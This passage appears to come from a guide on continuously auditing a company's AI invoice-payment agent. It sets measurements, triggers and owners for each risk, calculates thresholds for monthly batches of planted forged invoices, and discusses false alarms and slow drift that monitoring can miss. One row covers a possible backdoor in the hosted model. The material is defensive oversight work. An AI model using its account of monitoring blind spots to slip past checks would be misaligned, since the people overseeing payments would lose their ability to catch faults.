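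Two difficulties in the paper apply to the company. First, the right answer may arrive late or never. The company learns about a real wrong payment only when the supplier complains, which can take 60 days, but it knows at once whether a planted forgery got through. Second, auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has set the standard. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Its developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure. The company should therefore define "got through" before testing, for instance as any false account that reaches the final payment instruction.

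This is a position paper and doesn't report a trial of continuous auditing in a working company. Its worked examples concern fairness, which has clearer legal definitions than safety. The paper makes a good case for monitoring but offers little evidence about how well monitoring catches faults in practice.

### A measurement, a trigger and an owner

For each assumption in the scope statement, the company should name something to measure, the result that will reopen the assessment, and the person who must act on it. That person needs the authority to hold payments without asking for permission. The table lists all three for the invoice agent, using illustrative figures.

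| Assumption | Measurement | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% of forged emails get through | 200 forged test invoices a month | 23 or more get through | Head of payments |
| About 20 forged emails arrive a month | Requests that prove false | 29 or more in a month | Head of security |
| The verification service is wrong once in 1,000 checks | 1,000 representative test checks a month | 4 or more wrong answers | Purchasing manager |
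| The agent's tools and permissions are as recorded | Monthly comparison with the record | Any unexplained difference | Head of IT |
| The hosted model has no backdoor | None available | A new version, a report of a backdoor, or 12 months without a review | Head of IT |
| No breach affects both suppliers' email and the service | Notices from the firms involved | Any notice | Head of security |
| About 7 payments a month go wrong | Confirmed cases, counted after 60 days | 13 or more in a month | Finance director |

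An assumption that nobody can measure still gets a review date, as the one about the backdoor does here. The Chesapeake figures changed because of a scheduled review in 2017, and without it the old figures might have stayed in use longer.

The last row is a check on the others. If the planted tests look normal but suppliers report more missing payments, then either the tests no longer resemble the real attacks or money is going missing by a route that isn't on the map.

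Regular tests also improve the original estimates. The company's first test of the verification service was too small to rule out 9 wrong payments a month. If errors occur at the expected rate, the company would find 12 wrong answers in 12,000 after a year of monthly checks, and the highest plausible figure would fall to about 5 wrong payments a month.

### Setting the trigger for forged invoices

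The company sends its 200 forged invoices through the live checks but blocks the final transfer, so no money can leave. At a pass share of 7.5%, it should expect 15 to get through. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 3.7

Two standard deviations above 15 is about 22.4, so the trigger is 23. A result of 23 would suggest a pass share of 11.5%. With 20 real forgeries a month, that means 2.3 wrong payments from emails instead of 1.5, which raises the total from 7.0 to 7.8. The trigger is therefore reached just before the estimated total reaches the limit of 8.

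Suppose the provider drops a filter and the pass share returns to 20%, where it was before the company tightened its checks. Emails would then cause 4.0 wrong payments a month, bringing the total to 9.5. About 40 of the 200 test invoices would get through, and the chance of missing the change would be around one in 1,000.

The test is less likely to detect smaller changes. The total reaches 8 when the pass share is 12.5%, and at that level a single month's test would raise the alarm only about 70% of the time. Two months of testing would raise it about 91% of the time.

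When the company sends the invoices also matters. If it sent all 200 on the last day of the month, a filter that failed on the first day would go unnoticed for four weeks. It could instead send 50 a week and investigate if 8 or more got through. This would catch a jump to 20% in the share getting through within a week about 81% of the time, with one or two false alarms a year.

The test can also change what it measures. Staff who review doubtful invoices would see ten planted forgeries for every real one, which might make them more alert than usual, or so tired of forgeries that they stop looking closely. The company could run most of the tests on the automatic checks alone and send only a few through to staff.

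### False alarms and slow drift

Even if nothing has changed, 23 or more forgeries will get through in about 2.7% of months, or roughly once every three years. That is tolerable for one trigger. With ten independent triggers set the same way, about a quarter of all months would have at least one false alarm, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The bay's managers have faced a similar problem. A Chesapeake Bay Program (2022) document records that partners had gone back to local people several times to ask for more cuts, as models were updated and new loads were found, including Conowingo's. The partners feared that the process could lose credibility if plans kept changing. The changes tired people out as false alarms do, even though there were real reasons for them.

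The company can reduce the burden by starting with a small response. When the trigger is reached, the head of payments holds payments to recently changed accounts, checks which forgeries got through, and sends another 200. If the second result is also high, the assessor re-examines the email row and everything it depends on. If it is normal, payments resume, but the first result stays in the record to avoid repeating the deletion of the 2004 phosphorus sample.

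Raising the trigger to avoid false alarms would make slow drift harder to detect. If the pass share crept up to 10%, it would add half a wrong payment a month and use up half the safety margin, but the monthly test would detect the change only about 27% of the time. The company could instead add up three months of results. Without drift, it would expect 45 of 600 forgeries to get through. If it investigated at 58 or more, it would detect the rise to 10% about 63% of the time.

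It must also compare each result with the original 7.5%. If it compared each month only with the month before, the share could rise by half a percentage point a month for ten months, to 12.5%, without any single increase looking unusual.

Drift in several rows at once is even harder to catch. If every row in the scope statement grew by 15%, the total would rise from 7.0 to 8.05, over the limit of 8. But only about 17 of the 200 forged invoices would get through, and the increases would probably not reach any of the separate triggers. The finance director should therefore recalculate the total every quarter from the latest measurements and reopen the assessment if it exceeds 8, even if every row looks normal by itself.
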